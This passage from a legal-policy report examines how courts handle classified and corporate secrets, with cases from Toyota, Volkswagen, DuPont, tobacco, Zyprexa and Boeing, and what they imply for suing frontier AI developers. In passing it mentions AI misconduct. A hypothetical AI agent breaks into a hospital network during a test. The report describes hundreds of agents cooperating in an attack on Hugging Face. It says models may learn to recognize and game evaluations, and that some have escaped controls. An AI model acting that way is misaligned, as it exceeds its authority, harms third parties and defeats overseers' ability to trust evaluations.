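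In 2001 the plant's owner applied to store used fuel in concrete and steel casks on the site. The group asked the commission to study the environmental effects of a terrorist attack on the casks. The commission refused, arguing that an attack was too speculative and that a public review was the wrong place to discuss security. In 2006 the Ninth Circuit ruled for the group, holding that *Catholic Action* limits what an agency must publish but does not excuse it from doing the study. The court added that members of the public could still give the commission information even if it could not share its secrets with them.

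The commission's staff then studied the danger and concluded that an attack was very unlikely to release much radiation. The group asked for a closed hearing so that its own experts could check the secret assumptions behind that conclusion, but the commission refused. In 2011 the Ninth Circuit upheld the refusal, ruling that neither environmental nor nuclear law gave the group a right to a closed hearing. This left the group unable to properly check the study it had forced the commission to do. Outside the western states it might not have obtained even the study, because an appeals court in Philadelphia ruled in 2009 that the commission did not have to consider terrorism in an environmental review.

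### The methods compared

| Method | Does the judge see the evidence? | Does the opponent? | Does the public? | Can the case be decided? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State secrets privilege (*Reynolds*) | Sometimes | No | No | Sometimes, without the secret evidence |
| Stalemate over a contract (*General Dynamics*) | Only part | Cleared lawyers see part | No | No |
| Secret duty to assess (*Catholic Action*) | No | No | No | No |
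| Order against publication (*Progressive*) | Yes | Cleared lawyers do | No | Yes, but the order fails if others publish |
| Classified Information Procedures Act | Yes | Cleared lawyers see some; the defense may get substitutes for the rest | Usually only the substitutes | Yes, or the judge dismisses the charges |
| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court | Yes | No, though an outside adviser may | Some opinions, with redactions | Yes |
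| British closed hearing | Yes | A special advocate does; the party may get a summary | Only the open judgment | Yes |
| Nuclear licensing | Yes, the licensing panel does | Sometimes, after a background check | No | Yes |

### Commercial, contracted and classified AI

Most of these rules would not apply to a model that a company develops with its own money for its own customers. The presidential order on classification covers only information that the government owns or controls, or that others produce for it. A developer cannot itself claim the state secrets privilege, however dangerous its model is, but it can ask for a protective order like any company with trade secrets.

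Some commercial work may still involve official secrets. Anthropic, for example, has worked with the Energy Department's nuclear security agency to test what information its models can provide about nuclear weapons. If a plaintiff asked for detailed results of such tests, the government could step in and claim the state secrets privilege, even without being a party to the lawsuit. Defense work raises the same problem on a larger scale. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The government could claim the privilege for military details, though a contract does not make everything a developer does secret.

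Suppose a developer adapts its public model to find weaknesses in enemy computers for the Air Force. During a classified test, an AI agent breaks into a hospital's network and destroys equipment, and the hospital sues the developer for negligence. The Air Force claims the state secrets privilege over the test's targets and tools. The judge might let the hospital rely on unclassified evidence, such as the developer's usual monitoring practices. But if the developer's defense was that a secret Air Force order had required it to switch off the monitoring, the judge might dismiss the case. The hospital would have to pay for the damage itself, whether or not the developer had been careless.

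If the Air Force and the developer sued each other over the failed project, *General Dynamics* could leave each with the money it already had. A developer that foresaw this would ask for payment early. If prosecutors charged the developer with a crime, the Classified Information Procedures Act would apply, and the government might have to choose between disclosing secrets and dropping the prosecution. If campaigners asked a court whether the Air Force had assessed the dangers of the test, *Catholic Action* would probably prevent the court from answering. A British court could hold a closed hearing of the hospital's claim, even if the developer was a private company, but only to protect national security, not the developer's business.

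According to Elsea and Liu, the government can also show classified evidence to the judge alone when a company contests an order excluding it from federal technology contracts as a supply-chain risk. Anthropic has gone to court over a similar designation.

The surveillance court and the nuclear licensing panels have no authority over AI, so Congress would have to create equivalents for it. A licensing panel would probably be the better model for frontier AI, because it includes technical experts and can let cleared opponents examine the evidence. But the Mothers for Peace lost in 2011 because the commission could refuse them a closed hearing, so an AI statute would need to give qualified opponents a right to one.

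## How have courts dealt with companies' technical secrets in cars, chemicals, drugs and aviation?

Most of a frontier developer's secrets are commercial rather than military. Courts have dealt with such secrets in disputes over cars, chemicals, cigarettes and medicines, where companies often knew about a danger long before the public did. Aviation authorities instead keep crash investigators' conclusions out of damages suits and protect people who report mistakes, hoping to hear about dangers sooner.

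### Toyota's engine software

In September 2007, Jean Bookout was leaving an Oklahoma highway when she lost control of her 2005 Toyota Camry's throttle, the valve that lets air into the engine. She pulled the parking brake, which left a 150-foot skid mark, but the car hit an embankment and her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died. Bookout and Schwarz's family sued Toyota and blamed the software that controlled the throttle.

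US regulators received 3,054 reports of unintended acceleration in Toyota vehicles between 2000 and 2010, and asked NASA to look for an electronic cause. According to NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011), engineers tested six cars whose owners had complained and searched more than 280,000 lines of software. They found that complaints rose when the problem was in the news. They identified two ways the electronics might in theory open the throttle without recording an error, but found no evidence that either had caused the reported incidents. They cautioned that the lack of proof "does not mean it could not occur".

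Lawyers suing Toyota over sudden acceleration wanted their own experts to read the source code, the program as its engineers had written it. Toyota called the code its "crown jewels" but agreed in 2011 to let the experts read it. One of the lawyers expected the review to take as many as 12 experts a full year and cost up to $1.5 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toyota agrees to reveal computer code in sudden-acceleration cases* (2011).

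In *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration*, Barr (2013) recounts leading seven engineers who began reading Toyota's code in January 2012, in a secure room in Maryland. Guards made sure nobody carried paper in or out, or wore a belt or watch, according to Safety Research & Strategies (2013), a firm highly critical of Toyota. Barr's report ran to more than 800 pages.

At the trial in October 2013, Barr testified that an error could stop the part of the program controlling both the throttle and many of the failsafes. A driver could then lose control of the engine and the protection against that failure at the same time. His team had shown in real Camrys that such faults were linked to a loss of throttle control. Philip Koopman, a computer engineering professor, testified that Toyota had departed from accepted practice for safety-critical software. Toyota had also never checked the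 code on a backup chip, which a supplier had provided.

The jury awarded $3 million and found that Toyota had shown "reckless disregard", which allowed jurors to consider punitive damages. Toyota settled before they could do so. The case number on the District Court of Oklahoma County's *Transcript of Afternoon Trial Proceedings* (2013) shows that the suit was filed in 2008, so the plaintiffs had waited about five years for a trial.

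NASA and the jury reached different conclusions partly because NASA was looking for proof that electronics explained a pattern of complaints, while the jury had to decide only whether bad software had probably caused one crash. Barr's team also had more time than NASA. Barr testified that NASA had not seen all the code and that Toyota had wrongly told the agency the 2005 Camry had hardware to correct memory errors. But NASA reported that its access to the code was unrestricted.

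Nobody could confirm the fault in Bookout's own car, because a failure of this kind might leave no trace. Her lawyer thought the verdict rested partly on the skid marks, which showed she had been braking. The verdict therefore establishes that Toyota developed its software carelessly enough for a jury to blame the software, but it doesn't settle what happened in the car.

The clearest evidence of concealment concerned mechanical parts. In 2014, Toyota admitted misleading the public and regulators about floor mats that trapped the accelerator and pedals that stuck. According to the Justice Department, managers canceled a planned redesign of the pedal and told employees not to put the cancellation in writing, so that regulators would not learn of the problem. Toyota paid $1.2 billion under a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors file a charge and drop it if the company keeps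 its promises. An independent monitor reviewed Toyota's safety statements and reporting until August 2017, when, according to Automotive Fleet, prosecutors asked the court to dismiss the charge.

### Volkswagen's emissions tests

Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to cheat on official emissions tests, and the company's American diesel cars used it from the 2009 model year. The software recognized a test from clues such as speed and steering, then turned the pollution controls fully on. It weakened them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

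Outside testers found the discrepancy without seeing any code. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organization, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from diesel cars on ordinary roads. In 2014 the engineers reported that a Volkswagen Jetta had exceeded the limit by 15 to 35 times. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and offered a recall that did not fix the excess emissions. It admitted the cheating in September 2015, after federal and California regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesels for sale.

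Courts became important after Volkswagen confessed. In October 2016, Judge Charles Breyer approved a consent decree, a settlement that a judge can enforce as a court order. The decree required Volkswagen to offer to buy back nearly half a million cars, and to pay more if it did not remove or repair at least 85 percent of them by mid-2019. Volkswagen also had to pay $2.7 billion to reduce pollution elsewhere and invest $2 billion in electric vehicle charging and related projects. By 2020, it had paid American car owners more than $9.5 billion.

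Volkswagen separately pleaded guilty to crimes including obstruction of justice. Its employees had deleted thousands of documents when they learned that an order to preserve evidence was coming. Larry Thompson, a former deputy attorney general, was the company's independent monitor for three years. He examined how it certified its cars and handled employees' complaints, and in 2020 he certified its new compliance program. A monitor can check whether a company has better procedures, but three years of monitoring don't prove that its engineers would refuse to cheat again.

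The buybacks began just over a year after the confession, which is fast for a dispute of this size. The judge didn't have to decide whether the software existed or what it was for, and anyone could identify the affected cars by model and year.

### DuPont and C8

Wilbur Tennant, a West Virginia farmer, believed that a nearby DuPont landfill was killing his cows. His lawyer, Rob Bilott, normally defended chemical companies. According to Rich (2016), Bilott sued DuPont in 1999, and six veterinarians, three of whom DuPont had picked, blamed the cows' deaths on poor feeding and care.

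Bilott then learned of C8, also known as PFOA, a chemical that DuPont used to make Teflon. DuPont refused to share its records on C8 until a judge ordered it to. It then sent more than 110,000 pages in no particular order, and Bilott spent months sorting them. DuPont's researchers had found in 1961 that C8 could enlarge the livers of rats and rabbits, and the company had known since 1984 that the chemical was in the local water supply. DuPont had also found a very high concentration of C8 in the creek on Tennant's farm and had not told him. The company maintains that it gave regulators health information about C8 during those decades.

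The Tennants settled confidentially, which could have kept the evidence from everyone else who drank the water. But in March 2001 Bilott sent regulators a 972-page letter detailing the evidence. DuPont asked a federal court to stop him from giving the government what he had found in the case, and the court refused. The Environmental Protection Agency accused DuPont of concealing what it knew, and in 2005 DuPont agreed to pay $16.5 million without admitting liability.

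Local residents also brought a class action, a suit on behalf of everyone in the same position. Their biggest problem was proving causation, because studies of factory workers had produced inconsistent results, so the two sides agreed to investigate it. *The C8 Health Project* (Frisbee, Brooks and colleagues, 2009) describes a $107 million settlement under which DuPont paid to filter the water and three independent epidemiologists studied the residents' health. Each participant received $150 for completing a survey and $250 for giving blood. In 13 months, 69,030 people took part, and their typical blood level of C8 was about six times the national figure.

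The settlement made the scientists' findings binding, as Judge Stranch explains in *In re E. I. du Pont de Nemours & Co* (2022). If the panel found a probable link between C8 and a disease, DuPont could no longer deny that C8 can cause that disease, though it could still argue that something else had made a particular person ill. If the panel found no probable link, residents could never sue over that disease, even if later research discovered one. They also had to wait for the results before suing. In 2012, after seven years, the panel reported probable links to six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer, and no probable link to about 50 others.

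About 3,500 residents with the linked conditions then sued. DuPont lost the first three trials and settled most of the remaining cases in 2017. When Travis Abbott, who had testicular cancer, sued later that year, the trial judge did not let DuPont dispute again whether it had been careless, because three juries had already decided that. Abbott won $40 million. An appeals court upheld the award in 2022, and the Supreme Court declined to hear DuPont's appeal, according to Certpool's *E.I. du Pont de Nemours & Co. v. Travis Abbott*. A frontier developer that kept losing trials over the same safeguard could face a similar ruling, which would make each later suit cheaper.

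### The tobacco archive

Tobacco companies knew smoking was addictive and deadly while publicly denying it. Smokers began suing in 1954 but collected almost nothing for four decades, because the companies fought every case and few smokers could afford to keep going. The lawsuits of the 1980s did produce about 1.7 million pages of documents, according to *The Role of the Once-confidential Industry Documents* (Walburn, 1999).

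Minnesota, which had more money and patience, sued the tobacco companies in 1994 with the insurer Blue Cross to recover what they had spent on smoking-related illness. Their lawyers pursued the companies' files for more than three years. The judge made the companies hand over the indexes to those files that they had built for their own use, and the state's lawyers used them to work out which documents to request.

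The hardest dispute concerned nearly 40,000 internal documents, many of which the tobacco companies described as confidential legal advice. Legal privilege does not protect communications that a client uses to commit a crime or fraud. The judge applied that exception, and in April 1998 the companies lost their last attempt to keep the documents secret (Stawicki, 1998, *Pull Out...impact of Minnesota tobacco trial on national settlement*). A frontier AI developer that used its lawyers to help deceive regulators about a failed evaluation could lose the privilege in the same way.

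The trial's opening witness, Richard Hurt, directed the Mayo Clinic's Nicotine Dependence Center, yet he testified that he had been shocked by how much the companies knew about addiction and about manipulating nicotine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Papers Surprised Him, Expert Says*.

The tobacco companies settled for more than $6 billion in May 1998, before the jury reached a verdict. They also had to end billboard advertising and open a public archive of their documents. They said they could not get a fair trial in Minnesota, according to MPR News' *10 years ago today* (2008). In November 1998, a settlement with 46 other states required the companies to put documents online and keep adding to them until 2010. The two agreements have made about 70 million pages public, according to *Open doorway to truth*, a review of the Minnesota trial's legacy.

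The archive has outlasted the lawsuits. In 2006, a federal judge relied heavily on internal documents when she ruled that the companies had deceived the public for decades. The companies still withhold some records as legally privileged or as trade secrets. *Analysis of a tobacco vector and its actions in china* notes that researchers know much less about Japan Tobacco because it was not part of the November 1998 settlement.

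Some disclosures also depended on people who broke the rules. In 1994, someone leaked confidential documents from the tobacco company Brown & Williamson to Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco. The university's library made them available and won when the industry sued, according to *The move to open*.

### Zyprexa and the protective order

In the Zyprexa cases, Judge Jack Weinstein had to decide what to do about a leak from the lawsuit. Eli Lilly began selling Zyprexa, an antipsychotic drug, in 1996. Thousands of patients later sued, claiming it had given them diabetes. Weinstein oversaw the federal cases in Brooklyn, where a protective order let the patients' lawyers and experts read Lilly's internal documents but not publish them.

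In December 2006, David Egilman, one of those experts, sent some of the documents to James Gottstein, an Alaska lawyer who had subpoenaed them for an unrelated case. Gottstein passed them to *The New York Times*, which reported that Lilly had played down the drug's links to weight gain and high blood sugar and had encouraged doctors to prescribe it for unapproved uses. Lilly replied that the documents were selective and misleading.

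In February 2007, Judge Weinstein ruled that Egilman, Gottstein and the newspaper's reporter had conspired to evade the protective order. He ordered people who held copies of the documents to return them, but did not restrain the newspaper. He also left websites out of the order because including them would have achieved little. Egilman later paid Lilly $100,000. Yet in September 2008 the same judge cited the public's interest in the documents when he unsealed many of them in a related case. Four months later, Lilly pleaded guilty to promoting Zyprexa for an unapproved use and agreed to pay $1.4 billion in fines and civil settlements.

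The protective order let plaintiffs use the documents, and by January 2007 Lilly had agreed to pay about $1.2 billion to some 28,500 plaintiffs. Patients still taking Zyprexa and their doctors could not see the documents. Lilly strengthened its warnings about weight gain and blood sugar in October 2007. The leak may have hastened that change, but regulators were already reviewing the drug's risks.

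Weinstein had a serious reason to punish the leak. Companies are more willing to hand over documents when they are promised confidentiality, and leaks weaken that promise. But the expert had no quick, lawful way to warn patients. Bilott would have been in the same position if the court had granted the request by DuPont's lawyers to silence him. Judges could avoid the problem by stating in every protective order that lawyers and experts may report a danger to the responsible regulator.

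### Why crash investigators' conclusions stay out of court

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes but cannot punish anyone. Federal law bars the use of any part of the board's report on an accident as evidence in a suit for damages over that accident. Congress passed an early version of this rule in 1938.

If the National Transportation Safety Board concludes that a badly designed fuel valve probably caused a crash, a victim's family can't show the jury that conclusion. They have to hire their own experts to prove that the valve was at fault. They can use the separate factual reports, in which the board's investigators record measurements, photographs and flight data. An appeals court confirmed this distinction in *Chiron v. National Transportation Safety Board* (1999). The investigators can also testify about facts they observed, but they can't give opinions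 about the cause.

The board has few engineers of its own, so it asks the airline and the manufacturer to send people who know the aircraft. Those people have less reason to withhold information if the board's conclusion can't be used against their employer. The rule also leaves the question of fault to the jury, which might otherwise accept the government's answer.

Critics object that the arrangement favors companies. Manufacturers and airlines take part in the investigation and learn about the evidence early, while the board excludes victims' families and anyone who represents claimants. The families must then pay experts to repeat much of the work. RAND, a research organization, warned in *Safety in the Skies* (2000) that companies facing enormous lawsuits had a conflict of interest in helping the board find the cause. The rule on evidence doesn't remove that conflict, because the board's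 published conclusion can still guide the plaintiffs' lawyers and damage a company's reputation.

A second set of protections covers people who report mistakes before anyone is hurt. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard, after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

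In 1976, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and NASA set up a national system for reporting near misses in aviation. NASA runs it because pilots did not trust the FAA, which could suspend their licenses. NASA removes names before sharing a report. The FAA generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, but this protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

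Protection is weaker for reports that employees make to their own airline. In a suit over a 1995 American Airlines crash in Colombia, a federal judge recognized a limited privilege for such reports. In a suit over a 2006 Comair crash in Kentucky, another federal judge declined to, reasoning that Congress had restricted what the FAA could disclose but had not created a privilege in lawsuits. Employees who file reports therefore can't be sure that the reports will be kept from victims' lawyers.

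### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX crashes show how a safety investigation, a prosecution and civil suits can proceed at the same time. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia on October 29, 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on March 10, 2019, killing 157. In both cases, a faulty reading from a single sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down.

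Investigators worked fastest. Indonesia led the first inquiry with American help, and a month after the crash it published a preliminary report with flight data showing the repeated nose-down commands. The FAA had already told pilots how to respond to such a failure. In December 2018, its staff estimated that without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and grounded them only after the second crash.

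In January 2021, Boeing admitted to prosecutors that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides what training pilots need. As a result, pilot manuals did not mention MCAS. Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines, in return for deferred prosecution. A jury acquitted the only employee prosecutors charged.

In 2024, prosecutors concluded that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up an adequate program to prevent fraud. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal that December, partly because it gave the court too little say over the monitor. Prosecutors then decided to drop the charge under a new $1.1 billion agreement, which replaced the monitor with a consultant hired by Boeing. Judge O'Connor thought the new agreement did too little to protect the public, but he dismissed the case in November 2025 because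 he believed the law gave him no power to refuse.

Most families of the dead sued Boeing for damages. In the Ethiopian cases, Boeing accepted responsibility in 2021, and the families gave up their claim to punitive damages. As a result, the families did not have to prove that Boeing was at fault, but no jury would hear the full evidence of how the company had designed MCAS. The first jury to set an amount awarded one family $28 million in November 2025, more than six years after the crash.

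Shareholders got more access to the company's internal records. Delaware law let them inspect Boeing's records before suing, and Boeing gave them more than 630,000 pages. They used the records to argue that the directors had no system for overseeing aircraft safety, the same theory that succeeded against the ice cream maker in *Marchand*. In 2021 a judge let the case continue, and it settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid. The settlement also required Boeing to add a director with experience in aviation safety.

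### How far the comparison carries over to AI

| Case | What the company hid | How it came out | How long it stayed hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota | Accelerators that stuck or became trapped; its software was also secret | A criminal investigation; experts who read the code | Up to three years for the pedals; six years from the Bookout crash to the software verdict |
| Volkswagen | Software that cheated emissions tests | Outside road tests, then regulators' refusal to approve new cars | About seven years |
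| DuPont | Evidence that C8 was toxic and in drinking water | Documents from one family's suit | About 40 years for the first animal studies; 17 for the water |
| Tobacco | Knowledge of disease and addiction | Leaks, discovery and two settlements | About 40 years |
| Zyprexa | Internal evidence about weight gain and blood sugar | A leak from a lawsuit, then unsealing | Up to ten years |
| Boeing | The full reach of MCAS | Crash investigations, then a prosecution | About two years, until the first crash |

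In most of these cases, someone inside the company had recognized the danger and written it down, and courts were good at obtaining those documents. They should be equally good at finding out whether a frontier developer ignored a failed evaluation or misled a regulator about an alarm. The suits over ChatGPT also resemble the earlier cases because they have many plaintiffs, who can share the cost of experts, and records of the product's replies to them.

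But there may be no written record of why a model behaves as it does. Volkswagen's software detected tests because engineers had programmed it to, and investigators could find those engineers. A language model can learn to recognize a test without anyone intending it, so searching the developer's emails might show only whether staff had noticed. Toyota is a closer parallel, because the company had never examined some of its own safety software. Even so, Barr's team could read the code line by line, which nobody can do with a model's weights.

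Two methods from the car cases would still work for AI. Koopman did not need to find the fatal bug to show that Toyota had departed from accepted practice, and a plaintiff could likewise prove, without explaining a model's behavior, that its developer skipped standard tests. The West Virginia engineers caught Volkswagen by comparing a car's behavior in tests with its behavior on the road. Experts could similarly compare a model's evaluations with records of its real use.

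A settlement like DuPont's could also pay for research into whether chatbots harm their users' mental health. Independent scientists could compare conversation logs with medical records, if users agreed. The results would be harder to interpret than those for C8, which scientists could measure in blood. People who are already distressed may talk to chatbots more, so a link between heavy use and illness would not show which caused the other. Chatbots would also change during a study as long as the seven-year one on C8.

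Lawsuits are least suited to a single, sudden accident. There are no files from earlier victims, and one victim must pay for the whole inquiry. The first explanation may also be wrong. As Perez notes, OpenAI first described the Hugging Face attack as one system straying in pursuit of its test goal, but later reports showed hundreds of agents cooperating. Anyone who had sued in July, relying on the first account, would have asked for the wrong records.

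Air crashes are sudden too, and investigators usually explain them, but those investigators have advantages that don't exist for AI. Aircraft must carry recorders built to survive a crash, and a government agency can take the wreckage and question witnesses without the manufacturer's consent. Protected reports also reveal some dangers before the first accident, so some reformers want the same protection for AI developers' staff. Even so, a second 737 MAX crash killed 157 people after investigators knew about the nose-down commands in the first, because no authority had grounded the planes.

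## Can a court order a developer to stop?

A judge can grant an injunction ordering a frontier developer to stop training, testing or releasing a model. Judges often grant injunctions against, for example, a former employee who is about to reveal a trade secret, but much less often when the plaintiff fears an accident that has not happened yet. A narrow order, such as one requiring live monitoring of a hacking test, is therefore much easier to get than an order halting a company's research.

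### Temporary, preliminary and permanent orders

| Order | When a judge can grant it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary restraining order | Within hours or days, sometimes before the defendant has replied | In federal court, usually up to 14 days, with one extension, if the defendant had no notice |
| Preliminary injunction | After a hearing but before the trial | Until the case ends, which can take years |
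| Permanent injunction | After the plaintiff has won | Until the judge changes or ends it |

Federal judges decide whether to grant a preliminary injunction using a four-part test from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). The plaintiff must show that:

1. the plaintiff is likely to win the case;
2. the plaintiff is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, meaning harm that money paid later could not repair;
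3. the balance of hardships between the two sides favors the plaintiff;
4. the order is in the public interest.

In *Winter*, environmental groups wanted to limit the Navy's use of sonar in training off California because they believed it injured whales and dolphins. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the lower courts had been too lenient in requiring only a "possibility" of irreparable harm. It also held that the Navy's need for realistic training outweighed any harm to the animals, and that judges should defer to military officers about that need. If the Defense Department told a judge that it depended on a developer's frontier model, the developer could cite this part of the ruling.

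The justices in *Winter* also noted that the Navy had trained with sonar in the area for 40 years, so this was not a new activity with completely unknown effects. Someone suing a developer could argue that frontier AI development is such an activity. But the justices also said that a permanent ban on the sonar training would have been wrong, because the groups' legal claim was that the Navy had to prepare an environmental study. By the same reasoning, if a developer failed to publish a safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, a judge would be more likely to order it to publish one than to stop training its models.

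State courts have their own tests. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), California's supreme court made preliminary injunctions easier for public authorities to get. If the authority will probably win under a law that specifically allows injunctions, the judge presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can rebut this by showing that the order would cause it grave or irreparable harm. California could use this rule in its suit over the Hugging Face attack if it asks for an order before trial.

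A private plaintiff also usually has to post a bond, which compensates the defendant if the order was a mistake. Judges can set the bond low for public-interest groups, but a developer facing a month without sales would ask for a very large one.

### Posner's formula

A judge who rules before trial may be wrong in either direction. Judge Richard Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, proposed a formula for making the less costly mistake. The judge should grant the order if

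P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

where P is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial, Hp is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the judge refuses the order, and Hd is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge grants it. Harm to the public can be added to either side.

Suppose a plaintiff asks a court to order a developer to delay releasing a model, and has a 20 percent chance of winning the case. Refusing the order would cause $5 billion of irreparable harm, and granting it would cost the developer $1 billion. The expected cost of wrongly refusing is 0.2 × $5 billion, or $1 billion. The expected cost of wrongly granting is 0.8 × $1 billion, or $0.8 billion. Wrongly refusing has the higher expected cost, so the judge should grant the order even though the plaintiff will probably lose. With these harms, the judge should grant it whenever the plaintiff's chance of winning is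 above one in six.

Posner presented the formula as a summary of the existing test, not a new legal standard. Under *Winter*, a plaintiff with a 20 percent chance of winning would normally fail at the first step. The federal appeals court that covers California is somewhat more flexible. It accepts "serious questions" about who will win if the balance of hardships tips sharply in the plaintiff's favor, but the harm must still be likely.

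The case shows how much an early order can matter. Hospital Products, a small maker of surgical staplers, tried to drop its distributor, American Hospital Supply. A judge granted the distributor a temporary restraining order in June 1985 and a preliminary injunction in July. Two months later, Hospital Products filed for bankruptcy. The appeals court upheld the injunction, mainly because the company was insolvent and could not have paid damages after a trial. A plaintiff could make a similar argument about a disaster if the damages would exceed the developer's assets.

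Judge Luther Swygert dissented, objecting that nobody could put numbers into the formula and that the majority had not tried.

### A small chance of a catastrophe

Swygert's objection is especially serious when the feared harm is unlikely but enormous. P is the probability that the plaintiff wins, not the probability of a disaster, so the judge also has to weight the harm by its probability.

Suppose the plaintiff again has a 20 percent chance of winning and the order would cost the developer $1 billion, but the feared harm is now a $100 trillion catastrophe, roughly a year of the world's economic output. If the chance of catastrophe is one in 1,000, the expected harm is $100 billion, and the formula strongly supports an order. If the chance is one in a million, the expected harm is $100 million, and the formula strongly supports refusing one. The result changes at one in 25,000, and as with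 the Hand formula, nobody can measure the danger that precisely.

The problem is worse when the possible harm is human extinction. Law professor Eric Johnson's *The Black Hole Case* (2009) treats the loss of the Earth as an infinite harm. On that assumption, any probability above zero would justify an order, so a plaintiff could stop almost any experiment by imagining a way for it to end the world. A developer could answer that its model might help prevent some other extinction, such as one caused by an engineered virus. The formula would then have infinite harm on both sides and give no answer.

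*Winter* creates the opposite problem because it requires the harm to be "likely". A 1 percent chance of killing millions of people is terrible, but it doesn't make their deaths likely, so a judge who applied the test literally would refuse the order.

In an older case, an appeals court took low odds more seriously. In *Harris Stanley Coal v. Chesapeake & Ohio Railway* (1946), a railway in Kentucky sued to stop a coal company from removing the pillars that held up its mine, because the mountain might slide onto the tracks. Experts disagreed about the danger. The trial judge refused to issue an order, reasoning that a landslide would kill someone only if it hit as a train was passing. The appeals court reversed, saying that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

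Johnson concludes that judges can forbid conduct just because it is unreasonably dangerous, although they rarely do. This is partly because they are better at settling disputed law than at predicting future accidents, and partly because police and regulators usually deal with dangerous conduct first. The second reason is weaker for frontier AI, because no American official has clear authority to stop a dangerous model. But a plaintiff worried about a future model would have much less evidence than the railway, which could point to a particular mountain and to trains that ran beneath it. *Winter* has also since made "whatever odds" difficult to defend in federal court.

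### Gene-altered bacteria on a potato field

In the early 1980s, two scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to spray genetically altered bacteria on crops to protect them from frost. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded genetic research at the university, approved the test in June 1983. It would have been the first approved release of genetically engineered organisms into the open environment. The Foundation on Economic Trends, an activist group, and other plaintiffs sued, and in May 1984 a federal judge stopped the test about a week before it was due to start.

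Judge J. Skelly Wright (1985), in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler*, upheld that part of the order. NIH had to assess the test's environmental effects, including the chance that the bacteria would spread. It discussed this risk in only one sentence, copied almost word for word from the scientists' proposal, saying that few bacteria would travel and that natural processes would limit their survival. NIH had not considered what the surviving bacteria might do. The university argued that environmental law applied only to federal agencies, but the court could stop the university too because the test required valid federal approval.

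The plaintiffs did not have to prove that the bacteria were dangerous. A congressional report had described such releases as a "low probability, high consequence risk", but the judges did not try to calculate that risk. They asked only whether the agency had studied it, which they could determine by reading the file. The appeals court also narrowed the trial judge's order by canceling a ban on NIH approving any similar experiment.

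The order delayed the research without ending it. In 1986, another judge upheld a permit for a company to test altered bacteria, according to ELR's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986). The Berkeley scientists sprayed their potatoes in 1987, and no ecological disaster followed.

This approach would be harder to use today. Wright treated the missing study as an irreparable injury in itself. In *Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010), the Supreme Court held that a missing environmental study does not automatically justify an injunction. In 2025, it told judges to defer more to agencies about what such studies must contain. Frontier developers also generally don't need federal approval to train a model, so a court usually has no approval to cancel. If Congress created a licensing system, plaintiffs could challenge a carelessly granted license in the same way.

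### The black hole lawsuits

The Large Hadron Collider is a 17-mile ring beneath the French-Swiss border where physicists smash particles together. Before it started, some critics feared that a collision would create a microscopic black hole that would grow and swallow the Earth. CERN, the international organization that runs the collider, said there was no conceivable danger.

In 2008, Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider. The judge dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction because the United States had only a minor role in the project. In 2010, an appeals court agreed that the case could not continue, but because a speculative fear of future harm does not give a person standing. Germany's constitutional court also rejected a complaint about the collider that year. None of these courts decided whether the collider was safe, though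 it has since run for years without causing the harm the plaintiffs feared.

Johnson asked what a judge should have done if one of the cases had gone further. The *Daubert* test for expert evidence would have been little help, because the critics' theory could be tested only by running the collider, and the scientists whose acceptance mattered were the ones who wanted to run it. Experts on both sides could also have had a personal stake, since those for CERN could fear for their careers and those for the critics could fear for their lives.

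He proposes that a judge who can't check the physics should examine how the scientists reached their conclusion. The judge would look for four problems: a weak theoretical basis, mistakes in the work, a credulous or neglectful organization, and bias among the people who assessed the risk. For example, a judge could learn a lot from finding that every member of a safety panel hoped to use the machine.

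Johnson lists artificially intelligent machines among the technologies that might lead to a similar case. His method would work well in a case against a frontier developer. A judge could ask who wrote the safety assessment, whether they owned shares in the company, whether anyone outside the company could challenge it, and whether managers changed the standard after a model failed. These questions could expose a careless assessment, but they would not establish that the model was dangerous, because biased assessors can still be right.

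A judge would have more evidence in an AI case than in the collider cases, because experts can test existing models and some of those models have already escaped their controls. The industry is also less confident about safety than CERN was. Perez notes that more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers called in July 2026 for an international capacity to pace the development of automated AI research. A plaintiff would quote them, and the developer would reply that supporting such a capacity is not an admission that its next model is dangerous.

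### Has anyone tried to halt AI training?

People have asked courts to stop AI training, but mostly over the use of their data. The broadest request came in June 2023, when internet users accused OpenAI of training ChatGPT on their personal information. They asked a federal court in California to freeze commercial access to OpenAI's products, and their commercial development, until the company adopted safeguards. They dropped the suit that September without a ruling. In May 2024, a judge dismissed a similar suit by other plaintiffs, saying it was full of policy grievances that a court could not resolve.

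Narrower requests have had mixed results:

- In August 2024, Ireland's data protection regulator asked the Irish High Court to stop X from training its Grok model on Europeans' posts. X agreed to stop using the disputed posts, and made the promise permanent a month later.
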